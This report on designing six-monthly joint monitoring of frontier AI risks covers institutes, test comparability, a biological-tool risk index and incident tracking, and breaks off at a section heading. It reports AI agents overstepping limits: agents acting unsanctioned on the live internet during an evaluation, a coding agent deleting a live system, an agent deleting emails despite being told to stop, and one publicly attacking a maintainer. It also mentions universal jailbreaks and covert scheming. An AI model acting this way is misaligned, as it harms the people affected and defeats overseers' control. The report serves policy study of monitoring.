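# Joint monitoring of frontier AI risks every six months: design, cost and funding

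## What joint risk monitoring is and who does it now

Joint monitoring of frontier AI risks means that governments and independent researchers measure the dangers of advanced AI together, repeat the measurements regularly, and publish results that others can compare. Its purpose is to show countries whether the risks are rising. Much of the necessary evidence is already being collected. Government bodies test new models, companies test their own, non-profit groups publish assessments, and universities catalogue accidents. But they use different timetables and methods, so their results seldom show a trend that several countries could accept.

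Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI models available or in development at a given time, so the list of models to watch keeps changing. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Risk monitoring means repeating these tests and collecting records of use and incidents to track how risk changes over time. A monitoring round is one complete pass of selecting, testing, analysing and reporting. In a six-month cycle, rounds take place twice a year.

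The hard part of joint monitoring is making results comparable, because a score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. Evaluators normally cap the computing power that an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, may use on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, found that raising this cap changes both the agent's measured capability and how fast frontier AI appears to be advancing. Two institutes could therefore give the same model the same tasks and correctly report different scores because they set different caps.

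### How monitoring differs from evaluation, incident response and regulation

In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that in a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A release prompted this evaluation, which measured one model at one date. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a UK AISI post from October 2024, calls such a result a "snapshot" and adds that governments need repeat evaluations to follow capabilities and safeguards over time.

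Monitoring means repeating the same measurement to see how a risk changes. In UK AISI's tests through most of 2025, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. When the institute made the comparison in July 2026 with two newer open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the lag was 4 to 7 months. This suggests that offensive cyber skills now reach freely downloadable models sooner, which leaves defenders less time to prepare. The two ranges overlap, and the earlier numbers came from what UK AISI describes as similar internal testing, so the evidence supports a narrowing but not a precise estimate of its size.

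Incident response deals with one event. On 28 July 2026 UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. During a cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it and began an investigation. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring of test runs and reassessing how it designs them (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A monitor would record this episode as one entry and track whether such episodes were becoming more common.

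Finally, regulation puts duties on developers. In the European Union, companies with the most advanced models can meet their obligations under the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They also commit to deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories must monitor their own models after release, which makes this regulation similar to joint monitoring. But each company reports to one regulator and publishes summaries only as far as managing the risk requires. The AI Office could therefore learn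 a great deal while other countries remain unable to compare models or track changes from year to year.

### The four things a monitor can measure

A monitor can measure capabilities, safeguards, real-world use and incidents.

Capability tests give the earliest warning, since they show what a model could do before anyone has tried to do it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on tests since November 2023, reported that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. By May 2026, the institute found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster. Many capability tests run automatically, using a language model as an automated judge to score another model's answers in place of a person. UK AISI has used quick tests of this kind for triage, the fast sorting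 of many items to decide which deserve expert review. A surprising result triggers slower and deeper testing. The deepest tests include the uplift study, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without AI help.

Biological tools are AI systems specialised for biology, such as those that design proteins, and their makers may restrict who can use them. In October 2026 UK AISI published tests of whether general-purpose coding agents could rebuild such tools from limited published information. If they can, improvements in general coding ability weaken these restrictions, and a monitor that tracked only biology scores would miss the connection.

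All these results come from "controlled tests, not real-world use", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). The simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Tests also cannot register further gains once models solve them reliably. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that UK AISI had built, as Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026). They needed five hours, according to Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026). A series lasting several years therefore needs increasingly hard tests and a way to relate new scores to old ones.

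Safeguards limit how much of a model's capability an ordinary user can reach, and the Kimi K3 exercise shows why they need to be measured separately from capability. The two institutes tested American closed models with system-level safeguards switched off to see their maximum capability, but the public versions keep those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Although Kimi K3 ranks well below the leading models in capability, it may therefore be more useful to a malicious user without special access.

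How a monitor scores safeguards also matters. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail score would show no progress. But it also timed its experts, and reports that finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took them 40 times longer on one model than on another released six months earlier. Open-weight models have a weaker kind of protection because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy relatively easily, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) points out.

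Neither sort of test shows what people actually do with AI. UK AISI has started to study this by analysing 177,000 tools built for AI agents and inferring the tasks that agents perform. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a literature review and interviews with 14 experts, places the main blind spot between the laboratory and deployment. Its example is an Amazon Web Services coding agent that was given a routine bug fix in December 2025. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, and the service went down for 13 hours. A laboratory test of the underlying model would probably not have covered that combination of task, permissions and software. Companies hold much of the most informative data on use, such as internal logs. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), how to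 create incentives to collect such data thoroughly remains an unsolved problem, and current practice is "largely voluntary, fragmented, and weakly standardised".

Incident records show harm that has already happened, including kinds that nobody thought to test for. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that classifies more than 1,400 incidents from a public database. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searches conversations that users have posted online for signs of deception and similar behaviour by AI systems, and has documented hundreds of cases. But such counts also rise when more people use AI or become readier to report incidents. If reports double while the number of users grows fivefold, the rate per user has fallen. Incident data can therefore show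 whether risk is rising only when combined with usage data.

### Who does the measuring

In this report, an AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI, whatever its official name. Ten of these institutes, or the governments behind them, form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name, which reflects a shift towards the science of measurement, after a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The UK became Network Coordinator at that meeting, the UK government announced. In July 2026 members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice, which includes how to keep test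 settings and scoring comparable between evaluators.

China is not a member, although Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, two of the open-weight models that institutes most want to track, come from Chinese developers. Chinese researchers take part through other channels. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) with partners at Renmin University and Cambridge, and Chinese companies and universities contributed to the Singapore Consensus. The World Internet Conference report also calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable. It assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

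Company testers see the most because they can examine a model throughout its development, but they are judging their own employer's product. Their employers also decide who else can test a model before its public release. In late 2024, UK AISI and the US institute jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

An independent evaluator is free to choose its methods and publish its findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies its resources. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) adds that the evaluator must be able to run and repeat the tests, and must have an institution that lasts. A group that can publish whatever it likes can still fall short of this standard if its computing credits expire with the project. A lasting institution usually depends on core funding, which pays an organisation's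 standing costs rather than funding a single project.

METR, a research non-profit, is probably the best-known evaluator outside government. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites its frontier risk report for February to March 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for going further, with outside auditors who would check developers' safety claims against confidential information. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, though its title suggests that access alone is not enough.

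Universities supply many of the monitoring tools. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, the set of 41 software vulnerabilities that the British and American institutes used to test Kimi K3, and MIT runs the incident tracker. Academics also write much of the criticism of how governments test, including the paper by Adan and colleagues.

### What exists in December 2026

Several pieces of a monitoring system exist, but none is a repeated measurement that several governments run together. The UK has a national series of evaluations going back three years, and British and American testers work together when a release seems to call for it. There are also incident databases, a Global Risk Index and regular international syntheses. The International AI Safety Report, by independent experts, brings together existing scientific evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, according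 to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) web page. The World Internet Conference plans to publish its own report annually. Such syntheses can only be as comparable as the studies they gather.

The closest existing thing to joint risk monitoring is the joint testing exercise, an evaluation that several AI institutes design, run or analyse together. The Network has published three, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. These were less than six months apart, but each had a different subject and they do not form a series. Adan and colleagues looked for a later published exercise and found none, and UK AISI's list of publications up to 26 October 2026 does not include one either. UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), gives the Network's next step as more guidance,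 particularly on agents.

No official joint monitoring cycle is publicly known to run every six months, and no published document commits the Network to one. Members may be testing together without publishing the results, but that would not inform anyone outside the group.

The three competing proposals are joint monitoring rounds every six months, a permanent monitor outside governments and companies, and continuous warning systems with required testing at release. Their supporters disagree on how often to measure, how to share authority and access to models, how much of the work to automate, what it would cost, and where lasting funding could come from.

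## The case for joint rounds every six months

Under this proposal, AI institutes and outside research groups would test the same models with the same methods twice a year, and publish the results together on dates announced in advance. Supporters want something like the inflation figures that statistical offices publish. One month's price index is of little use by itself. It becomes useful because the office collects prices the same way the next month and publishes on a date that ministers cannot move. The Network's three joint testing exercises each covered a new subject, so nobody can compare their results to see whether a risk grew between them.

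Fixed dates make it harder to delay bad news, because a government that wanted to hold back a finding until after an election would have to explain a missing report. Fixed dates may also improve access to information. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a white paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, observe that people in industry know more than anyone else about AI capabilities and risks. They think companies may share more of that knowledge if asked at regular intervals, but nobody has tested this.

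Sharing the work would help smaller institutes. Building a good cyber test takes specialists whom Kenya or Singapore may not want to hire for a single exercise, but either could run a test that another member had built. Running the same test in two places also reveals differences in set-up, such as the cap on computing power per task, before anyone mistakes them for differences between models.

Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* summarises a panel session that made the most direct call for a six-month interval. The speakers wanted independent monitoring every six months, possibly inside an AI safety institute with links to governments and international bodies. They also wanted assessment results shared through a network of vetted users, with several levels of confidentiality, so that developers would not keep them to themselves. For the assessments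 they drew on an index of biological tools from the policy research institute RAND Europe, which is the best worked example of a method that a joint round could repeat.

### How the Global Risk Index scores biological tools

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in September 2025. Zakaria (2026), one of the index's co-authors, sets out six steps in the presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*.

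The team first divided the field into eight categories. Some cover design, such as protein engineering, viral vectors, small biomolecules, and genomes. Others cover prediction, such as predicting a pathogen's properties or how it interacts with its host. The remaining two are immune-system modelling with vaccine design, and the planning, simulation and automation of experiments. The team then searched every category and found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. Third, it cut this list to 57 state-of-the-art tools from 24 countries.

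The later steps score the shortlisted tools. A landscape assessment describes the field as a whole, including when and where the tools appeared and which stages of developing a biological weapon they might assist. A separate assessment covers each tool's maturity, availability and capabilities relevant to misuse. The last step combines these judgements into a composite score, which places the tool in one of three groups.

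The team rated 13 of the 57 tools Red, meaning that it recommended action, and 15 Amber. Amber tools warrant follow-up assessment case by case, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The other 29 needed no immediate action. A Red rating is a reason to examine a tool more closely, but does not prove that anyone could build a weapon with it. Zakaria describes the exercise as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, for instance by using them interactively.

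The score covers availability as well as capability, so a tool can become more worrying without any new science. Google DeepMind, for example, restricts its protein-design system AlphaProteo to selected researchers. If a developer in that position released the trained parameters, the tool's score should rise even though its capabilities stayed the same. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the highest-risk group, or 8 of the 13 tools, were fully open source. Nobody can recall those eight, but a monitor could record when each new tool became fully open source, which a one-off survey could not do.

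The field also changes quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. If that pace holds, a 2025 list will omit most of the leading tools by early 2027. This is a strong reason to repeat the index, though it does not determine how often.

### What the index's producers say about repeating it

Neither Zakaria's presentation nor RAND's account mentions a six-month interval, so people who cite the index in support of a six-month cycle are adding that interval themselves. Zakaria gives one aim of the project as a "structured & repeatable approach" to assessing tools, but doesn't say how often to repeat it. Before the index existed, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also left the interval open. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues advised the government to review the scientific literature and consult experts,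 and to repeat the exercise "regularly". RAND has since begun building a successor to the index, the Risk Index Observatory, which would be updated continuously instead of in rounds.

The index's producers also stop short of proposing a joint round. Two research organisations made the index, and the earlier advice from Smith and colleagues gave the job to one government, with the UK's science and technology department leading and the UK institute carrying out the reviews. Zakaria recommends helping governments, industry and researchers act on the results, which is different from having them produce the results together. RAND plans software that finds new tools and screens them before experts look at them. Neither account gives a budget or staff numbers.

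A companion piece from the same think tank, *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)* by Smith, Rose and colleagues, makes a better-developed argument about resources. It compares reviewing the literature with testing the tools directly. A test of whether a protein-design tool can produce new toxins is useless for a genome-assembly tool, which does not design proteins, so each kind of tool would need its own test and specialists. Some tests would also be dangerous, because they involve completing a step in developing a weapon and leave a record of how to do it. A literature review avoids most of these problems and costs less, so it can cover the whole field.

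Smith and colleagues then describe a review that narrows in stages. Reviewers survey many tools and pick out the high-risk kinds. If the literature leaves an important question open, experts test a few of those tools by hand, and what they learn can become an automated test for later models. Halstead takes much the same position in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI. He proposes that governments list the capabilities they fear, estimate the risk from each, and then check published papers for signs that released tools have them.

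A literature review suits a twice-yearly cycle fairly well, since a team can reread papers more easily than it can rebuild a laboratory test. Its weakness is that reviewers see only what developers choose to publish. A company that stops publishing details of its best tool could receive a lower rating than an academic group that describes everything. This bias may well get worse, since Teran (2026), in a commentary on AI and biology, reports that companies increasingly build their advantage on closed datasets.

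### What a second round would need

Suppose a second round of the index shortlisted 60 tools and rated 18 of them Red, raising the Red share from 23% to 30%. The tools might have become more capable, or developers might have opened up tools they used to restrict. But the team might also have shortlisted more tools from the riskier categories, or its raters might have become stricter. Only the first two explanations involve a change in the tools or in access to them, and readers could not tell from the Red share alone whether either was right.

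A joint round could separate them by rescoring the original 57 tools under the original rules and scoring new tools as a separate group. Raters would also rescore a few of the original tools using the old evidence, without seeing the earlier scores. Higher scores on the same evidence would mean the raters had changed. Small changes would still mean little with so few tools, because a single tool moving into the Red group raises that group's share by almost two percentage points.

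Someone outside the team would need to be able to check all this, which is difficult at present because the index does not publicly name the tools it scored. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a student paper written for a hackathon, treat the omission as a deliberate precaution against misuse. To compare the index's protein-engineering category with British and American rules, they had to assemble a substitute list from a public database. It contained 42 American and 11 British models and missed some influential ones, including ProteinMPNN. The project is slight evidence about the index itself, but it fairly shows what outsiders can do without the list. Whoever runs a repeated index would have to give some independent researchers access to the names.

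The same problem affects figures from different studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets the index's result beside another study's finding that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. The two studies covered different sets of tools, so a reader cannot work out how many of the 13 Red tools have safeguards. A joint round would rate the tools on a single list and check the same tools for safeguards.

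### Reports that already follow a schedule

Scientific advice to governments has been moving towards shorter cycles. When the United Nations was planning a scientific panel on AI, the draft resolution asked for one report a year. Morse and colleagues proposed adding more frequent reports that would feed into it. Four working groups would each publish a semi-annual report and then an update six months later, and a committee of experts would build the annual report from these. The group on capabilities and risks would have 15 to 20 specialists, at most three of them with ties to industry, and would meet every two weeks. Morse and colleagues suggested UK AISI as its vice-chair, on behalf of the other institutes, because it had experience of organising the International AI Safety Report and could coordinate the two processes. Working groups could also issue special reports on urgent matters.

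The UN adopted a less demanding schedule. General Assembly resolution 79/325, of August 2025, created a panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The panel must produce one summary report a year, for presentation at a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and its co-chairs are to update the Assembly up to twice a year. Those updates are all that remains of the six-month schedule, because the working groups have no duty to publish every six months. The panel's task is to synthesise existing research. The working groups in the Oxford plan would also have summarised findings without testing any models, so either version would need someone else to supply comparable measurements.

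The International AI Safety Report has gone further in practice by publishing updates between its full editions. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Its writers decided that a year was too long to wait, so they published two shorter Key Updates in October and November 2025. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and cited the Global Risk Index about a month after the index came out. Readers of the full editions alone would have waited until February 2026. The updates got new evidence to governments sooner, but they did not repeat any measurements. Each had its own theme, and the gaps between the four publications ranged from about one month to nearly nine.

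One body, the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), publishes on a six-month schedule. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* describes the series as a regular assessment of AI and the life sciences. Each scan looks three years ahead and draws on published research, company disclosures, 10 to 20 experts, and an international working group that comments on the draft. NTI invites earlier participants back alongside new ones, which gives the series some continuity. The schedule was irregular at the start, as the first scan, for winter 2025–2026, came out in March 2026 and the second came out in the spring, only about three months later.

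Teran's commentary on the second scan illustrates what this kind of monitoring can deliver. She reports that the trends from the first scan had mostly continued as expected. Protein-design tools had improved, and coding agents had opened computational biology to many more researchers. New experiments suggested that AI gave substantial help with computational work but did not yet significantly help novices at the laboratory bench. A minister could use these findings, but a judgement that progress is steady cannot show whether it was faster than in the previous six months. That would require a score measured the same way both times. The scans make it plausible that a small team can keep up the pace, but they provide little evidence about whether ten institutes could do so while running tests together.

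NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, have separately started work on common measurement. Their international working group on biological capability evaluations will publish findings on method and voluntary conventions for reporting results. The group brings a Chinese partner into a discussion that the Network cannot hold by itself, because China is not a member. If the conventions become widely used, the organisers of a joint round could adopt them instead of negotiating their own.

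All these efforts leave open how independent of governments the scientists should be. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argued for two separate assessments. The UN would lead a political process that included every member state and covered AI broadly. Independent scientists would write an annual report on the risks of advanced AI, hosted by a body such as the network of AI safety institutes. Trying to combine the legitimacy of the UN process with the speed and rigour of the scientists' report in one document would probably weaken that document. Six-monthly rounds belong with the scientific assessment. The UN panel could then use their results in its annual report without having to negotiate them.

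### A six-month calendar

No institution has published a full timetable for such a round. The illustrative timetable below covers 26 weeks, from the beginning of January to the end of June, with the next round starting in July.

| Weeks | Step | Who does it | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Scope | Network institutes and independent evaluators | A public list of models, tests and settings |
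| 4–7 | Access | Developers, with one institute coordinating | Working access for every test team |
| 8–15 | Testing | Pairs of institutes; research groups for biological tools | Raw scores and full records of test runs |
| 16–19 | Analysis | A joint team of institute and university statisticians | Comparisons with the previous round |
| 20–23 | Review | Outside scientists, developers and security officials | Corrections, and a list of details to withhold |
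| 24–26 | Publication | A board of scientists | A public report and a restricted annex |

In the first three weeks, the institutes and evaluators would choose, say, eight general-purpose models. Three would come from the previous round, because retesting some old models is the only way to tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or from the tests. They would also publish their test settings before anybody knows the results, and set a closing date. A model released after that date would wait for the next round, unless it looked alarming enough for a special report of the kind that Morse and colleagues suggest.

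The next step is getting access to the models, and four weeks may not be enough. For an open-weight model, the teams need only download a copy and find the computers to run it. For a closed model, the coordinating institute would have to agree terms with the developer, including whether testers can switch safeguards off. If a company refused, the public report would list the refusal beside the other companies' results, which gives the company a reason to cooperate, though hardly a decisive one.

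During the eight weeks of testing, two institutes would run each important test separately. If the British and Japanese teams got different results from the same model, they could compare their records while both still had access to it. Research groups such as RAND Europe would meanwhile update the index of biological tools from the literature and pass the few most worrying cases to government specialists. An uplift study with human volunteers would often take longer than eight weeks, so it would run alongside the rounds, and its results would go into whichever round was open when it finished.

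The analysts would then report each risk as a change since the last round, with a margin of error, and would have to say when the tests had become too easy to measure further gains. In review, outside scientists would check the reasoning, and developers could correct factual mistakes about their models but could not veto conclusions. Security officials would mark details that might help an attacker. They would have to give the board a written reason for each cut, because they could easily use the power to withhold information for security to hide embarrassing findings.

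The board would publish the scores, the methods and the trend for each risk. The restricted annex, available to participating governments and vetted researchers, would hold the names of Red tools, the most sensitive test questions and any working methods for defeating safeguards. Halstead argues that governments should not publish even literature-based assessments, because collecting scattered findings in one place can draw attention to dangerous ones. But if governments published nothing, the public would have to take any claim about rising risk on trust. RAND's plan for its observatory is a reasonable compromise, with summaries on a public website and detailed assessments for trusted government users. A joint round could improve on it by letting a few independent evaluators read the annex and state publicly whether the main report reflects it fairly.

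### Whether agreement among governments would soften the findings

Critics of joint work often point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line and by consensus, so a few determined delegations can weaken or remove a sentence. In April 2014, for example, the full report on reducing emissions included figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, but governments cut them from the summary. Ten governments measuring AI risk would have similar temptations, because some host the companies whose models are under test and others hope to attract them. A finding that everyone can accept may be too vague to act on, and negotiating it could take up much of the six months.

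Morse and colleagues proposed a different rule for the UN panel. A council of 40 member states would try for consensus on the annual report but could approve it by a two-thirds majority. The scientists' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. A single objecting state could record its dissent in a footnote but could not block publication. Morse and colleagues defended this rule partly on the grounds that a one-year cycle leaves much less time for negotiation than the IPCC has.

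The supermajority rule makes the report's wording hard to change, because 27 states would have to agree to any amendment if all 40 voted. But approving the whole report would also take 27 votes, so 14 states voting together could delay its publication.

Their proposal has a stronger safeguard for the semi-annual reports. A working group would release its report as a public draft once its members had approved it, and the final version would require only consultation with the expert committee. The council of states would vote only on the annual report. The findings would therefore be public before governments began to negotiate, and anyone could compare the two reports. The scientists would still have to agree among themselves, which can also weaken a report, so Morse and colleagues ask them to include every credible position instead of seeking wording that everyone can accept.

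Joint rounds could go further, because a measurement needs less negotiation than a summary of a whole science. The institutes have to agree on methods, but they would do so before they know whom the results will embarrass. After that, each result is a measurement, such as whether a model finishes a simulated attack in three runs out of ten. If the British and American teams interpret that result differently, the report can print both interpretations beneath the same number. The choice of what to test would still be open to pressure. A government that cannot alter a score can still argue in the first three weeks that a certain model or risk should wait for a later round, and its partners may give in to avoid a dispute. The best remedy is probably to publish every proposed test that the group rejected, with the reasons, and to let independent evaluators run those tests and publish what they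 find.

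## The case for a permanent monitor outside governments and companies

A permanent outside monitor, rather than governments, would choose which models and risks to monitor, and it would watch all the leading developers continuously. Bollinger and colleagues make the fullest case for one. They argue that governments have national interests, so security agencies that run monitoring tend to look for foreign adversaries and neglect the AI systems used in their own country's institutions. Companies have commercial interests, and they weaken their safety commitments when competition gets intense. Neither governments nor companies have much reason to watch every model and share what they find.

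The argument for continuous monitoring is that some risks grow in the workplace while the model stays the same. When an agent proves useful, staff check its output less carefully, lose track of what it has done, and let it make decisions that nobody meant to hand over. Testing the model in January and again in July would show no change. A monitor would have to record how the organisation used the agent at first and track how that use changed.

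### A federated monitor that starts from public information

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts from fields including AI security, cyber defence, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations. The interviewers promised not to reveal who said what, which helped people from organisations that seldom share analysis to speak openly but also prevents readers from checking how many experts supported any particular point. The interviews are informed opinion about what might work. Nobody has tested the whole design, and Bollinger and colleagues call their frameworks exploratory.

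The monitor would be federated, meaning that many organisations would contribute under shared standards and no single country would control it. Governments, AI institutes, universities, civil society groups and individual investigators could take part. One analyst might follow purchases of AI chips through company filings, while another might search developer forums for reports of agents behaving oddly. Disease surveillance already works this way, combining reports from many local observers. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a partial precedent. It collects public information about nuclear programmes, but uses it to supplement inspections, which the AI monitor would not have.

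Public information comes first because anyone can start collecting it without legal powers or a company's permission. The proposal rates 12 kinds of evidence by how easily an outsider could detect each one and how much it would reveal. Only two rate high on both. One is conversations shared by users in which an AI system manipulates people or ignores what they asked. The other is output that goes far beyond what the task needed, or that is very sophisticated for a trivial goal. Unexpected connections to outside computers would reveal just as much, but outsiders could rarely see them without a regulator's help. For AI systems already working inside an institution, the proposal recommends examining procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, which analysts have long used to uncover fraud.

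Bollinger and colleagues strictly separate monitoring from incident response. The monitor would continuously track what agents are doing, detect when they depart from what their operators authorised, and warn people before the damage became irreversible. Another body would coordinate action after a confirmed incident, since one that tried to do both would probably do neither well. The separation also makes the monitor easier to create, because a body that only reports needs no authority to shut anything down. However, its warnings achieve nothing unless a government or company acts on them.

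The most revealing evidence is private, so the proposal relies on government AI institutes to help the monitor obtain it. The institutes have the technical standing to check the monitor's methods and the official status to bring countries together. They also have working relationships with developers, including some pre-release access to models. But they cannot compel companies to cooperate, so that access depends on goodwill. Relying on the institutes also compromises the monitor's independence, because a body designed to stand outside governments would get its best data through government agencies. An institute that received logs in confidence might not be free to share them with the monitor.

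The closest existing models for such a body are METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit evaluators that work with both companies and governments. Bollinger and colleagues think foundations could pay for most of the new body, at about $50 million for its first two to three years. They expect attackers to want the information it gathered, so it would need security comparable to that of the companies it monitored. They also warn that political interest might fade, citing a study of 43 runs of a simulation exercise called Intelligence Rising, in which early attention to AI safety tended to give way to complacency once the players had taken their first steps. A permanent monitor would therefore have to keep producing findings that are useful to people who do not expect a catastrophe.

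### Collecting incidents from public posts

The Loss of Control Observatory comes closest to the kind of monitoring the proposal describes. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who leads the observatory's research, advised Bollinger and colleagues throughout their work, so the two are not independent. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) explain the observatory's method. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers or users did not intend, and for related behaviour such as openly ignoring instructions.

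Their software searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mentioned AI along with a term for deception or a shocked reaction. Each post also had to contain an image or a link to a shared chat. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the software collected 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones and kept anything doubtful, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read those posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The team had instructed it to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. After merging posts about the same event, the team had 698 incidents.

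The total of 698 incidents depends heavily on the cut-off score of 5. A post scores 5 when it contains clear evidence and an innocent explanation is less plausible, but the evidence is incomplete, the behaviour is minor, or there are doubts about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182.

Two experts scored 52 posts by hand to check the automated judge, Opus. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus agreed with their combined scores at 0.77. This is encouraging, but Opus's agreement on new posts may be somewhat lower, because the team chose it for doing best of nine models on those same 52 posts.

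In the highest-scoring incident, with 8 points, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. When the maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this. In another incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, and the team found no catastrophic scheming. The collection establishes that some behaviour previously seen mainly in experiments also happens in ordinary use, which laboratory tests could not have shown.

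It is much weaker evidence of a trend. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaints cannot explain the whole rise. But several companies released new agents during those months, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changes in reporting could have contributed.

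The latest figures are also hard to interpret. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports more than 300 cases for July 2026, almost double the June total. The month to 12 March had already produced 319, so June's total must have been roughly half the March figure, and the July increase is not clear evidence of rapid growth. Either incidents fell in the spring and then recovered, or the observatory changed how it finds or scores them. The observatory counts incidents by month but has released its results irregularly. The first came out as a paper in the spring, and the July figures appeared in late August after the observatory shared them with The Guardian, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

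The most serious objection is that people who post on X are a biased sample, more likely than most to work in technology. Confidentiality rules often prevent employees from sharing transcripts, and a hospital patient who gets a deceptive answer from a chatbot may never realise it. The observatory also lacks the usage data needed to calculate a rate. Relying on X as the only source is a further weakness, because Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, whose Grok models appear in the observatory's data.

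Shaffer Shane and colleagues reply that public reports are useful even when they are incomplete. They compare the observatory to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report suspected reactions to medicines. The regulator uses clusters of these reports to decide where to look, not to measure how common a reaction is. The researchers recommend adding Reddit and GitHub as sources, giving preference to chat links because users cannot doctor them, and checking the results against experiments and companies' own data. These steps would make individual incidents more credible and widen the sample, but only the companies' data could show how common such incidents are.

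Contributors to a federated monitor would need common definitions, because existing incident counts cannot be meaningfully added together. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, added 148 incidents from May to July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). The observatory found about 300 in July alone, and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in the organisation's own incident monitor, covers all of those July cases in a single record.

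### How Concordia AI combines capability and safety

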